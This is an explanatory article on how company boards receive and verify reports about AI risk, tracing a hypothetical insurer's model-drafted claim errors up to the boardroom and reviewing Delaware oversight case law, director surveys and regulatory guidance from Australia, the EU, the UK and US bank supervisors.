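# Board reporting on AI risk: the minimum oversight system, and whether directors can verify what it tells them

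## What a board can see of its company's use of AI

Board reporting on AI risk is how a company's directors learn what could go seriously wrong with the artificial intelligence it uses or sells. It includes the papers sent to the board, the rules on which incidents must be reported to directors and how fast, and the checks that help directors decide whether to believe the papers. Companies had such arrangements for safety, fraud and cybersecurity long before language models, and courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, hold directors to a duty of oversight that requires some kind of reporting system. AI makes reliable reporting particularly difficult. Many companies now let software draft letters, contracts or code, and they tell their boards that a person checks the drafts. How much this should reassure directors depends on how well that person can tell a sound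 draft from one that is fluent but wrong, and a company can repeat the statement for years without measuring that ability.

### Directors, executives and committees

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest decisions, and monitors the main risks. The executives, known as management, run the business from day to day and write most of what the board reads.

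Most directors of a large listed company are non-executives, who know it mainly through its papers, its presentations and the people management brings into the room. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, describes boards that meet periodically, serve part-time and rely heavily on information others present. In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of more than 500 senior executives, the leading constraints were directors' bandwidth and the pace of change, according to the summary in Corporate Compliance Insights' *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026). A board that meets six times a year and gives AI twenty minutes each time spends two hours a year on it.

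Boards divide their work among committees, small groups of directors who study a subject in detail and report to the full board. Nearly every listed company has an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and internal controls and tends to take on any risk not assigned elsewhere. Technology committees are newer. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026), a memorandum from the accounting firm EY, reports that 17% of S&P 500 companies have one, up from 10% in 2018. Most companies have instead added AI and cybersecurity to the duties of an existing committee, usually audit.

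*US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) describes how the boards of three large companies divide AI oversight differently. Meta assigns AI to a committee on privacy and product compliance, and Citigroup's technology committee reviews management's policies on generative AI. At Lockheed Martin the full board keeps primary oversight, while the audit committee looks at AI in finance and accounting, another committee at AI in classified programmes, and the governance committee at a goal for training AI developers in ethical principles. A split like Lockheed's sends each question to directors who know the subject, but it leaves anything outside those three areas to the full board, which has the least time for it.

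### From a desk to the boardroom

A hypothetical insurer uses a language model to draft its decisions on home-insurance claims, and a claims handler reads each draft before it goes out. A handler notices that one draft refuses a flood claim by citing an exclusion that isn't in the customer's policy. She deletes the paragraph, writes the correct decision and opens the next claim.

The incident may go no further, because the claims system stores the letter that was sent but not the draft. If she mentions it to her team manager, he opens the incident log, which has a category for handler error and one for system outage. He picks handler error, so the record of the incident leaves out the software.

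The risk function, the staff who collect such entries from across the company, finds eleven wrong drafts among that month's 4,000 letters. That is about 0.3%, within the tolerance of 1%. All eleven concerned flood claims under one old policy. There were only 60 of those, so the rate for these customers was 18%. Nobody concealed the 18%, but the monthly template has room for only one figure for the whole division.

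The executive committee, made up of the chief executive and the heads of the divisions, next sees a single page on operational risk. The claims division has added a comment saying that the drafting issues were isolated and corrected before sending, and that human review is in place. Each statement is defensible, although "isolated" is a guess. The entry is marked green. The board's audit committee receives several hundred pages of papers each quarter, and the matter takes up one line on a technology slide: "AI-assisted claims: green. All output subject to human review." The committee's chair then has five minutes to brief the full board and spends them on a cybersecurity project.

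The incident was nearly lost at the desk, then hidden in an average by the risk function, and the wording sent to the executives made it sound less serious. Some of this filtering is appropriate, because a board that received every faulty draft in the company would learn nothing from them. But each level filtered incidents by size, and this one mattered because it was part of a pattern.

The record was also incomplete before any filtering began, because the eleven drafts are only the ones somebody noticed. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit psychologists call automation bias. If a handler missed the false exclusion in a twelfth letter, there would be no entry for it, but the line on the slide would still be true because a person did review that letter.

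### Three lines of control, and the difference between a report and a check

Large companies commonly arrange their controls in three lines. The first is the business itself. At the insurer, that means the handlers, the team manager and the head of claims, who own the risk because they take it. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who write the rules, set the tolerances, gather the numbers and are supposed to challenge the business when the numbers look odd. The third is internal audit, which is independent of the managers it checks and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. This lets bad news reach the board without going through the executives.

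Everything the insurer's directors heard about claims came from the first two lines, so it was reporting, which is management's account of its own work. Assurance is an independent check that a report is accurate or that a control works as described. The head of claims is reporting when she writes "human review in place". An internal auditor could give the audit committee assurance by drawing 300 sent letters at random, comparing each with the customer's policy and telling the committee how many were wrong.

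Assurance can also cover less than directors suppose. An auditor might confirm only that every letter carries a handler's sign-off. That independent check establishes that the review took place, but not whether it catches mistakes. A director who reads that internal audit has "tested" human review therefore needs to ask which of these the auditor checked. The outside accountants who audit the financial statements will rarely help, since a few dozen wrongly refused claims would not change the accounts enough to concern them.

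### Four ways a company can use AI

At the insurer, a person checked the model's output before it reached the customer. Where staff do this, the board most needs to know how good the checking is. Where software blocks payments, answers customers, changes prices or runs code on its own, directors need to know what limits the company has put on its actions, and how soon somebody would notice a mistake and be able to undo it. An organisation chart may not show which case applies, because a handler who approves a draft every ten seconds is formally a reviewer but in practice not much of a check.

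AI also arrives inside software that a company bought for another purpose. A supplier of recruitment or accounting tools adds an AI feature in an update, and staff begin to use it without a new purchase or approval. The remedy is an AI inventory, which lists the AI systems in use with an owner and a risk level for each. Few boards seem to have pressed for one. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, surveyed people on public-company boards for its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), and 23% of 146 respondents said that their board had conducted an audit to find out where the company currently uses AI.

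The staff of companies that build and sell AI may understand the model well but see little of what customers do with it, and one fault can reach every customer at once. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are the extreme case. Deloitte, in guidance for boards, places companies on a continuum, from those that use AI as a tool to those whose core business is AI, and expects the board's approach to vary with the company's position. A company can also be at several points on this continuum at once. A&O Shearman's *The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) makes a similar point about a company's several roles in the supply of AI, and adds that easy access to tools for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, has multiplied the uses a company has to govern.

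### What surveys find

In June 2026, 65% of 132 public-company directors put AI among the top issues for their board's next quarter, up from 27% early in 2025 (Sikora, 2026, *NACD Quarterly Survey*). Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* bases its headline figure on a survey of 772 directors and senior executives worldwide, run with BoardProspects. The full report (Protiviti, 2026) adds that AI is on the agenda of every meeting at 63% of the organisations that see high returns from it and at 13% of those that see low returns. The respondents judged their own returns, and a company whose AI projects are going well has more reason to put them in front of directors, so frequent discussion may not be the mark of a proactive board that Protiviti takes it to be.

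A smaller American survey, Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025), suggests that most large companies have no regular schedule for discussing AI at board level. Among the 56 responses to the question, 70% of large companies put AI on the agenda ad hoc or as needed, and none did so at every regular meeting, compared with 13% of mid-sized companies that did. Since the 2023 survey, the share of companies where AI had never been on a board or committee agenda had fallen by 35 percentage points, and the share discussing it ad hoc had risen by 22 points. When asked what boards regularly receive, 22% of large companies mentioned the current inventory of AI tools. Only 50 people answered that question, so that is eleven companies at most.

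In NACD's 2025 table, 62% of the 146 respondents said that their board had set aside time for a full-board discussion of AI, while 6% said that their board had established metrics for management's reports. Those 6%, or nine boards, are the ones that have decided what they want to be told. Other boards may still receive AI reports, with numbers that management chose.

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), of roughly 600 directors of American public companies, provides more recent evidence on the quality of the reports. According to a Spanish press account, OKdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, about 82% of directors said that metrics linking AI's results and risks to business performance were fair or poor, or that they did not receive them. The information on AI strategy was rated good or excellent by 46%, and 35% worried about over-reliance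 on AI output, which may weaken human judgement.

In Deloitte's *Governance of AI*, a 2025 survey, 31% of respondents say AI is not on the board agenda and 66% say their boards do not know enough about it. Both figures are widely repeated. McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* (2026), an article on how boards should adapt, cites a reprint of the Deloitte report and a McKinsey board survey from 2024, so both surveys it relies on are older than the article.

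Company filings are another source of evidence, and analysts can count what companies disclose in them without depending on who answers a questionnaire. Wenger did this for Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, and *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) extended the firm's counts to this year. ISS, Glass Lewis's main rival, published *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), and its affiliate ISS-Corporate, which advises companies, looked at the S&P 500. EY read the filings of 80 Fortune 100 companies, and Cybersecurity Dive reported the results.

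| Companies | Board oversight of AI | AI policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 100, 2025 | 54% | 45% | Wenger |
| Fortune 100 (80 companies), filings to July 2025 | 48% | no figure | EY, in Cybersecurity Dive |
| S&P 500, 2025 | 22% | 24% | ISS-Corporate |
| Russell 1000, annual meetings to June 2026 | no figure | about 21% | Castro and colleagues |
| 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | 8% | 9% | ISS |
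| European large companies, 2026 | about 70% | over half on the Continent, over 40% in the UK | Castro and colleagues |

The American figures are mostly consistent with one another. The 22% of the S&P 500 is about 110 companies. If the analysts counted alike, which they probably did only roughly, the 54 companies that Wenger found in the S&P 100 would be about half of those 110, and the 110 would be nearly half of the 245 that ISS found among 3,048. Disclosure is most common among the biggest companies and becomes much rarer below them. It is also less common than warnings to investors about AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025.

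Wenger's numbers imply that about a third of the S&P 100 had given AI to a named committee. EY's count for the Fortune 100 is 40%, up from 11% a year before. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) applies that 40% to cybersecurity, apparently by mistake, since the figure appears under the heading on AI and cybersecurity oversight was already nearly universal. In NACD's survey, 27% said that their board had written AI into a committee's charter.

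It is harder to establish how many boards have approved an AI policy. The table's policy column counts policies that companies disclose, regardless of who approved them, and Wenger counts a clear description of the principles that govern a company's use of AI as a policy. The closest figure is from NACD's survey, in which 36% of respondents said their board had adopted an AI governance framework.

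Nearly all of these counts come from firms that sell governance advice to companies or investors, and a wide gap is good for their business. Surveys may also understate the gap, because directors who respond are probably more attentive than those who do not. In counts based on filings, a company whose audit committee studies a monthly AI report but never mentions it publicly is recorded as having no oversight, while one sentence in a filing is enough for a company to be recorded as having some.

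Directors need to know the minimum reporting arrangements that courts, regulators and investors will accept. Even if every board had a committee, a policy and a quarterly report, directors would still need a way to find out whether "all output subject to human review" means that anyone catches the errors, because they cannot sit beside the claims handler.

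## The legal minimum for a board's reporting system

Delaware judges have set the minimum for companies incorporated there, almost entirely in cases that ended before trial. The usual case is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whom the company sues, so to take that decision away from it, a shareholder must set out detailed facts showing that too many directors cannot judge the matter impartially, for example because they probably face liability themselves. When the directors ask the court to dismiss the suit, the judge takes the shareholder's factual claims as true and decides only whether they are enough for the case to continue.

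### From Caremark to Stone v. Ritter

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. Chancellor William Allen, the senior judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Prosecutors had accused Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees, of paying doctors to refer patients. The affair cost the company about $250 million, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

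Allen accepted that directors may assume their employees are honest until they have grounds for suspicion. But he held that directors must also try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system that the board has concluded is adequate. An adequate system routinely brings the board appropriate information in good time. Directors use their business judgment to decide how detailed that information should be. They become liable only through a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and Allen's example was a board that made no attempt to set up a system.

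Caremark's directors were far from failing that badly. The company had written rules for contracts with doctors, which lawyers generally reviewed every year, and a board committee had received a report from the outside auditors that found no material weakness in the company's controls. Allen thought the claims were extremely weak, but he discussed the duty at length because he had to judge whether the settlement was fair. Under the settlement, the directors paid nothing, and the company agreed to changes such as a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year.

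Ten years later the full Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). Under that decision, directors can be liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

The defendants in *Stone* were directors of AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches. Two men had used accounts at a Tennessee branch for a Ponzi scheme, and bank staff had failed to file the suspicious-transaction reports that federal law requires. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The Treasury's financial-crimes bureau concluded that the board and management had not adequately overseen the bank's anti-money-laundering programme.

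The shareholders still lost. Their own complaint included a report by the accounting firm KPMG, which described a compliance department of nineteen people whose head had presented to the board in each of the last five years. The board had approved a written policy, and one of its committees reviewed the programme every quarter. The shareholders also conceded that the directors had received no red flags, meaning warnings that call for a response. Holland accepted that employees might have failed to report deficiencies to the board, but saw no basis for holding the directors personally liable for that.

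### Why the shareholder has to prove bad faith

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which means informing themselves and paying attention, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in its interests. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, although he too required a lack of good faith. Holland placed it under the duty of loyalty. He reasoned that a director acts loyally only if she believes in good faith that she is serving the company, and that a director who deliberately ignores a known duty is not acting in good faith. A shareholder who proves an oversight claim has therefore proved a breach of loyalty, which the charter clause doesn't cover.

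The same requirement makes the claim very hard to win, because the shareholder has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Neither carelessness nor a disastrous result is enough. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. He defended the high bar, arguing that it makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards.

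This means that the law protects directors who make sincere mistakes about AI. If the directors of the hypothetical insurer read "All output subject to human review" every quarter and took it to mean that the claims handlers caught the errors, they would be wrong but not in bad faith. Allen wrote that directors may sometimes be misled even when the reporting system is rationally designed. Their position would be weaker if they suspected that the review caught very little and chose not to ask, because Holland's second ground covers directors who deliberately keep themselves uninformed.

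### What the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing lacked

AmSouth's directors won because the bank's reporting arrangements reached the board. At Blue Bell Creameries, one of America's largest ice-cream makers, they apparently did not. In early 2015 listeria from its plants killed three people, and the company recalled every product and laid off more than a third of its workforce. The Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on the shareholder suit that followed, *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), lists what the board lacked according to the complaint: a food-safety committee, a process for the full board to address food safety, and a protocol for telling directors about food-safety reports and developments. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, a law firm's note, adds that the board did not regularly set aside meeting time, such as quarterly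 or twice a year, for food-safety compliance.

According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the directors argued that Blue Bell had plenty of controls, including sanitation manuals, outside testing and audits, compliance with federal and state rules, and management's reports to the board on operations. The Court of Chancery agreed and dismissed the suit, reasoning that the shareholder was really complaining about how well the controls worked. The Supreme Court reversed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes its holding that nominal compliance with regulations did not imply that the board itself had a system for monitoring food safety. During a crucial period, management had received warnings about contamination, but according to the shareholder, the board had received no material information about food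 safety.

A company's use of AI can easily fit this pattern. The company may have an AI policy, test results from its supplier and staff who check every output, but its directors may never hear about any of them.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to an aircraft maker in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. According to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, the judge, Morgan Zurn, concluded that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board set up no safety oversight before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first crash and the second. According to Studybuddy Pro's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a brief for law students, no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, and safety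 was not a regular item on the board's agenda.

Neither court found that the directors had breached their duty. Strine held that the shareholder's allegations supported an inference of bad faith, so the suit could go on. Zurn let the claim against Boeing's directors proceed and dismissed the one against its officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. In their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors stressed that she had ruled at an early stage on a partial record. The parties settled before a trial could complete that record, and Zurn held a hearing on the settlement in February 2022.

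A later suit against Boeing's directors, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), failed in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Zurn, by then a justice of the state's Supreme Court, heard this case too. On August 13, 2026, she dismissed all the oversight claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, report that she emphasised the deference Delaware courts give to directors. The 2021 ruling is therefore a poor guide to a shareholder's chances, even at a company where safety is plainly the central risk.

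### Officers, and a claim that reached trial

Directors depend on executives for information, and in January 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to executives. It refused to dismiss a claim against a former McDonald's officer who had led human resources. Pierluigi Matera, who teaches corporate law at Boston University, describes the result in *Algorithmic Oversight* as a duty within each officer's own domain, and adds that lawyers still debate the extension. He takes it to mean that officers must pass credible warnings up to the board and not suppress them. At the insurer, this would apply to the head of claims if she counts as an officer. Because the claim requires bad faith, she would not be liable for calling the faulty drafts "isolated" on a guess, but she might be if she knew about the 18% error rate on flood claims and left it out.

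A shareholder lawsuit against Meta's directors and officers came closest to producing a judgment on the facts. A September 2026 post by Yehonatan Shiman, in the *duty of oversight* archive of Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, the CLS Blue Sky Blog, discusses the $8 billion claim. The case went to trial on July 16, 2025, and was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company director to reach trial in Delaware. The parties settled on the second day, so no judge decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

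### The least a board could point to

These cases yield a short list of things that a board should be able to show about any central risk.

1. The directors have considered whether the reporting system is adequate and concluded that it is. This comes from *Caremark*, where Allen made the board's own good-faith judgment the core of the duty. A minute recording the discussion would be the natural evidence.
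2. Someone on the board has the subject. Blue Bell had neither a food-safety committee nor a process for the full board, and Boeing had no committee with specific responsibility for aircraft safety. *Marchand* leaves the board free to choose between a committee and the full board.
3. The subject comes up on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Its absence counted against both boards. AmSouth's directors, who won, had a committee review every quarter and a presentation every year.
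4. A protocol tells management which matters it has to bring to the board. Blue Bell's lack of one is the clearest lesson of *Marchand*, because the warnings existed and stopped at management.
5. The directors respond to the warnings they receive. Under *Stone*, consciously failing to monitor a working system is a ground of liability in its own right, and the Boeing ruling of 2021 applied it to the months between the two crashes.

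AmSouth also had a named officer, a specialist department and a written policy. These helped its directors win the case, but the court did not say that a board without them would lose.

The insurer's board would do reasonably well against this list. Its audit committee receives papers every quarter, the papers include a line on AI-assisted claims, and the board has ignored no warnings, since none has arrived. It lacks a protocol, because nothing obliges the claims division to report a pattern of wrongful refusals upwards, and there is no sign that its directors ever discussed whether the line on AI-assisted claims was adequate. A shareholder suing the board could cite both gaps. But nothing on the list requires anyone to check that what the board reads is true. AmSouth's directors received regular reports on a programme that was failing, and the Supreme Court judged their good faith by their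 effort to set up a reasonable system.

### When AI is mission-critical

Courts do not expect a board to do all this for every risk. They look hardest at mission-critical risks, meaning those so central to the business that the board itself has to monitor them. Strine reasoned that a company that sold only ice cream could thrive only if customers trusted that it was safe, and that federal law also heavily regulated the company's food safety. No court has set a formula for which risks are mission-critical, but there is good reason to treat a risk that way if a failure would endanger people or the company's survival, or would concern a legal duty central to what the company does.

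A bank that relies on machine learning to flag possible money laundering would meet this description. Matera gives financial institutions as an example of companies where AI has gone from tool to infrastructure. AmSouth paid $50 million after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. If software decided which transactions employees saw, one systematic error could cause the same breach at every branch, and employees would have no chance to question the transactions it missed. The board of such a bank should expect regular reports on how the software performs.

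Suppose an ice-cream maker's staff use a chatbot to write advertisements and summarise meetings. They may use it every day, and it may embarrass the company, but a bad advertisement does not make anyone ill or breach food law, so the chatbot is not mission-critical and the board has no special duty to monitor it. That would change if the company let a model decide which listeria results needed a second look, because the model would then be part of food safety. Since the classification depends on what each system does, a company needs an inventory of its AI systems before its directors can apply it.

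The insurer is a harder case, and a lawyer could reasonably argue it either way. Deciding claims is the service its customers paid for, which is a reason for board attention, but the known errors affected eleven letters and a handler corrected each of them. The answer depends heavily on how many errors nobody caught, which the insurer doesn't know.

Some companies that disclose no board oversight of AI may be legally exposed, while others use AI in ways that a Delaware judge would not expect a committee to follow. Disclosure counts therefore don't show how many boards fall short of the legal minimum.

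### Whether AI raises the bar

Matera argues that AI changes the relevant evidence but not the legal standard. Directors still breach their oversight duty only through bad faith, and they need not understand how a model works. He expects courts to look for proof that they engaged with the subject, an argument he makes most fully in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Good evidence would include minutes that record a substantive discussion, periodic reviews of how a system performs, and a named manager responsible for it. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts and officers, but Matera warns that this protection may be weak for a board that delegates everything and never revisits the arrangement.

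Under the doctrine, a board cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appears, so a company that never measures its reviewers will produce fewer red flags than one that does. Matera's answer to this problem is that evidence of a broken monitoring system is itself a red flag. His examples include a model whose performance declines, alerts that become rarer or stay steady for no clear reason, and a gap between what the system reports and what regulators or whistleblowers say. At the insurer, the equivalent might be a quarter in which handlers corrected no drafts while complaints about refused flood claims went up. Matera's answer works only if someone shows the directors both figures together.

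The same cases can also be read as setting a standard so low that a nearly empty system passes. Holland spoke of directors who fail to implement "any" system, and Allen left the level of detail to the board. A 2021 article in the *Washington University Law Review* cites an earlier argument that the duty had stalled and become "largely symbolic". The Columbia blog's news links for November 23, 2026 include a Sidley post headlined "Chancery Says Solid Safety Reporting Is Best Practice, Not Disloyalty Evidence", which seems to mean that weak safety reporting does not by itself prove disloyalty.

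This reading is more convincing on the quality of information. The directors in *Stone* won, and the shareholders had conceded that there were no red flags, although Matera describes it as a case in which liability depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations. The case shows how far a regular reporting system protects directors even when the information in it is poor.

It overstates what the system has to cover, though. Blue Bell had manuals, outside audits and management reports, but its directors still failed to get the case dismissed because, on the shareholder's account, none of these brought food safety to the board. The court required directors to try to set up a "reasonable" board-level system. A thin report to the board on the right risk may therefore protect directors better than a thorough programme that reports only to management. A quarterly line about human review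 might well be enough, if the directors believed it and nobody had told them otherwise.

### No ruling on AI yet

It is not yet known how a Delaware judge would apply any of this to AI. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in the legal news service Law360 on May 14 that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim based on AI risk. AI-related lawsuits have continued since then. In November 2026, the Columbia blog linked to a headline about a Delaware challenge to Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, but that case appears to be about a decision the company made rather than a failure to oversee. The blog's links from late October to November 23 include no ruling on an AI oversight claim. An editor chose those links, and they are not a search of court records, but a first ruling of this kind would probably have been included.

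The first court decision on a board's oversight of AI will most likely be on a motion to dismiss, as in *Marchand* and both Boeing cases. Directors would learn from it which gaps in their oversight look bad enough for a suit to continue, but probably not how accurate a report on AI has to be.

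## What regulators and investors expect boards to receive

Delaware judges leave the content of an AI report almost entirely to the directors. Regulators and investors are more specific, but some of their demands are more binding than others. Breaking the EU AI Act can bring a fine. A supervisory expectation is a regulator's published view of how a firm should run itself. Ignoring one doesn't in itself break a rule, but the supervisor may see this as a sign that the firm is failing in a wider legal duty to manage its risks. Investors enforce their policies through votes on directors, and UK listed companies may depart from the governance code if they explain why.

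### APRA's letter to Australian financial firms

On 30 April 2026 APRA (2026), Australia's prudential regulator, wrote about AI to all the banks, insurers and pension-fund trustees it supervises. In late 2025 it had examined a selected group of the large ones. All the firms it examined were adopting AI, and many were trialling or introducing it in areas such as claims triage, loan applications and fraud detection. APRA did not publish the number of firms it examined and gave its findings in words like "few" and "many", so they cannot be compared with the survey percentages, but its staff dealt with the firms directly.

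Boards were keen on productivity and customer experience, but many were still acquiring the technical knowledge to challenge management on the risks. APRA also criticised boards' overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries, with too little examination of unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations. Vendors want to sell, and even a scrupulous one mostly knows how its model performs on its own tests. The supplier of the hypothetical insurer's drafting tool would not know that the model invents exclusions in one old flood policy.

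APRA expects boards, "at a minimum", to understand AI well enough to set strategy and challenge management. It also expects them to oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite, meaning the amount of risk the board has agreed to accept. That strategy needs effective monitoring and reporting, including on outside suppliers, and clear triggers so that the firm can act in time when a system does not work as expected. The insurer's tolerance for faulty drafts was a kind of trigger, but it applied to the whole division. A separate tolerance for each type of policy would have caught the errors on flood claims. APRA's letter does not say how often boards should receive reports or list the figures they should contain.

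An attachment for executives sets out expectations for the work behind the board's report: an inventory of AI tools and uses, clear ownership of each system from design to retirement, staff training, and human involvement in high-risk decisions. Firms had tended to treat AI as "just another technology" and had weak controls over systems already in use. Some depended heavily on one supplier, and contracts rarely dealt specifically with audit rights or changes to the model. At such a firm, the model behind a product could change without the executives or the board finding out.

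The regulator found that firms relied for assurance on checking a sample at a single point in time, which it considers badly suited to models that learn, adapt and degrade. Few firms monitored continuously, and many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI, particularly software that acts on its own. A random sample is still the most direct way to learn how many of the insurer's letters were wrong, but it would be a mistake to keep relying on the result after the supplier has updated the model.

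The letter sets out supervisory expectations and adds no binding rules. Thomsons' *From awareness to action* treats the letter's governance points as guidance on how to meet CPS 234, APRA's binding standard on information security. Clayton Utz's *APRA's AI letter*, a law firm's note, describes the letter as a move from telling firms that the existing framework covers AI to telling them specifically what APRA expects. APRA also warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and pursue enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to control AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

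Four months later, APRA published *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026) with ASIC, the regulator of financial markets and conduct. It summarises nine meetings in June and July with more than 380 organisations, mostly about cyberattacks that use the most capable AI models. Participants thought that weak escalation arrangements could do as much damage as weak technical controls, because an attack may leave no time to refer decisions upwards. The paper therefore suggests that directors ask whether the firm has already made its main decisions on escalation, shutdown, recovery and communications, and whether anyone has tested them under pressure. If directors would first debate a key decision during an incident, the firm should treat that as a priority gap.

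The authority of these questions is debatable. Corrs' *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, a note from another law firm, describes the August paper as a single statement of the regulators' expectations, and ASIC (2026) announced the paper together with a preparedness checklist for boards and executives. But most of the paper records what participants said, and it presents the questions as examples of what participants thought boards should be asking. The April letter is firmer authority for what a board must have, but the August paper is more useful for testing whether a trigger would work.

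### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on AI uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness, and setting prices for life and health insurance. Home-insurance claims are not on the list, so these duties probably would not apply to the insurer's drafting tool, even though a wrongly refused flood claim can seriously harm a household.

Article 14 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, noticing anomalies, overriding its output and stopping it. The people in charge of oversight must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

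Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

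This is law, but companies do not have to comply yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

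Neither article mentions the board. The Act also sets no test for "competence", so a deployer could offer a training course and an organisation chart as evidence of it. A reviewer who has finished the course and has the authority to reject drafts may still accept most of the wrong ones.

### The UK board's declaration on controls

Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, the board should review the company's risk management and internal controls at least once a year. The annual report should declare whether the material controls were effective at the balance-sheet date, and describe any that were not and what the company is doing about them. The provision applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, so companies whose financial year is the calendar year will publish their first declarations in early 2027. Companies can either follow the provision or explain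 why they have not, and it does not require an outside auditor to check the declaration.

The board decides which controls are material. In its guidance, the Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the code, mentions controls over new technologies such as AI as possible material controls. If the insurer were listed in London and counted human review of AI drafts as a material control, its directors would have to declare whether the review worked. A sign-off on every letter would be weak evidence that it did. The directors could also leave human review off the list, and they would have some reason to do so if they doubted the reviewers. Provision 29 could therefore improve the evidence only on the controls a board chooses to name.

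### Bank guidance on models

The main US guidance on banks' use of statistical models was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until the three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinds the OCC's version of the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve lists SR 11-7 as superseded.

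The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is softer. According to the guidance, failure to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism, although agencies may still act on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. It is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes an inventory of models as common practice and calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with the independence and standing to bring about change. It also recommends comparing a model's output with what actually happened.

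The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. It also gives a bank's board no role. The 2011 text called for senior management to report regularly to the board on significant model risk, so the revision dropped the part that dealt most directly with what directors should receive.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, partly fills the first gap. Its title is now the federal government's term for AI. It gives the agency's examiners a framework for assessing generative and agentic systems, and ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure and to how much the software can do by itself. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

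Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what internal reports may contain under the framework: material uses and their owners, significant changes, control exceptions, incidents, compensation for customers, concentrations, and assurance results. The board and senior management "may" receive information on material uses. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes how often "may" and "could" appear in the framework. The framework creates no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

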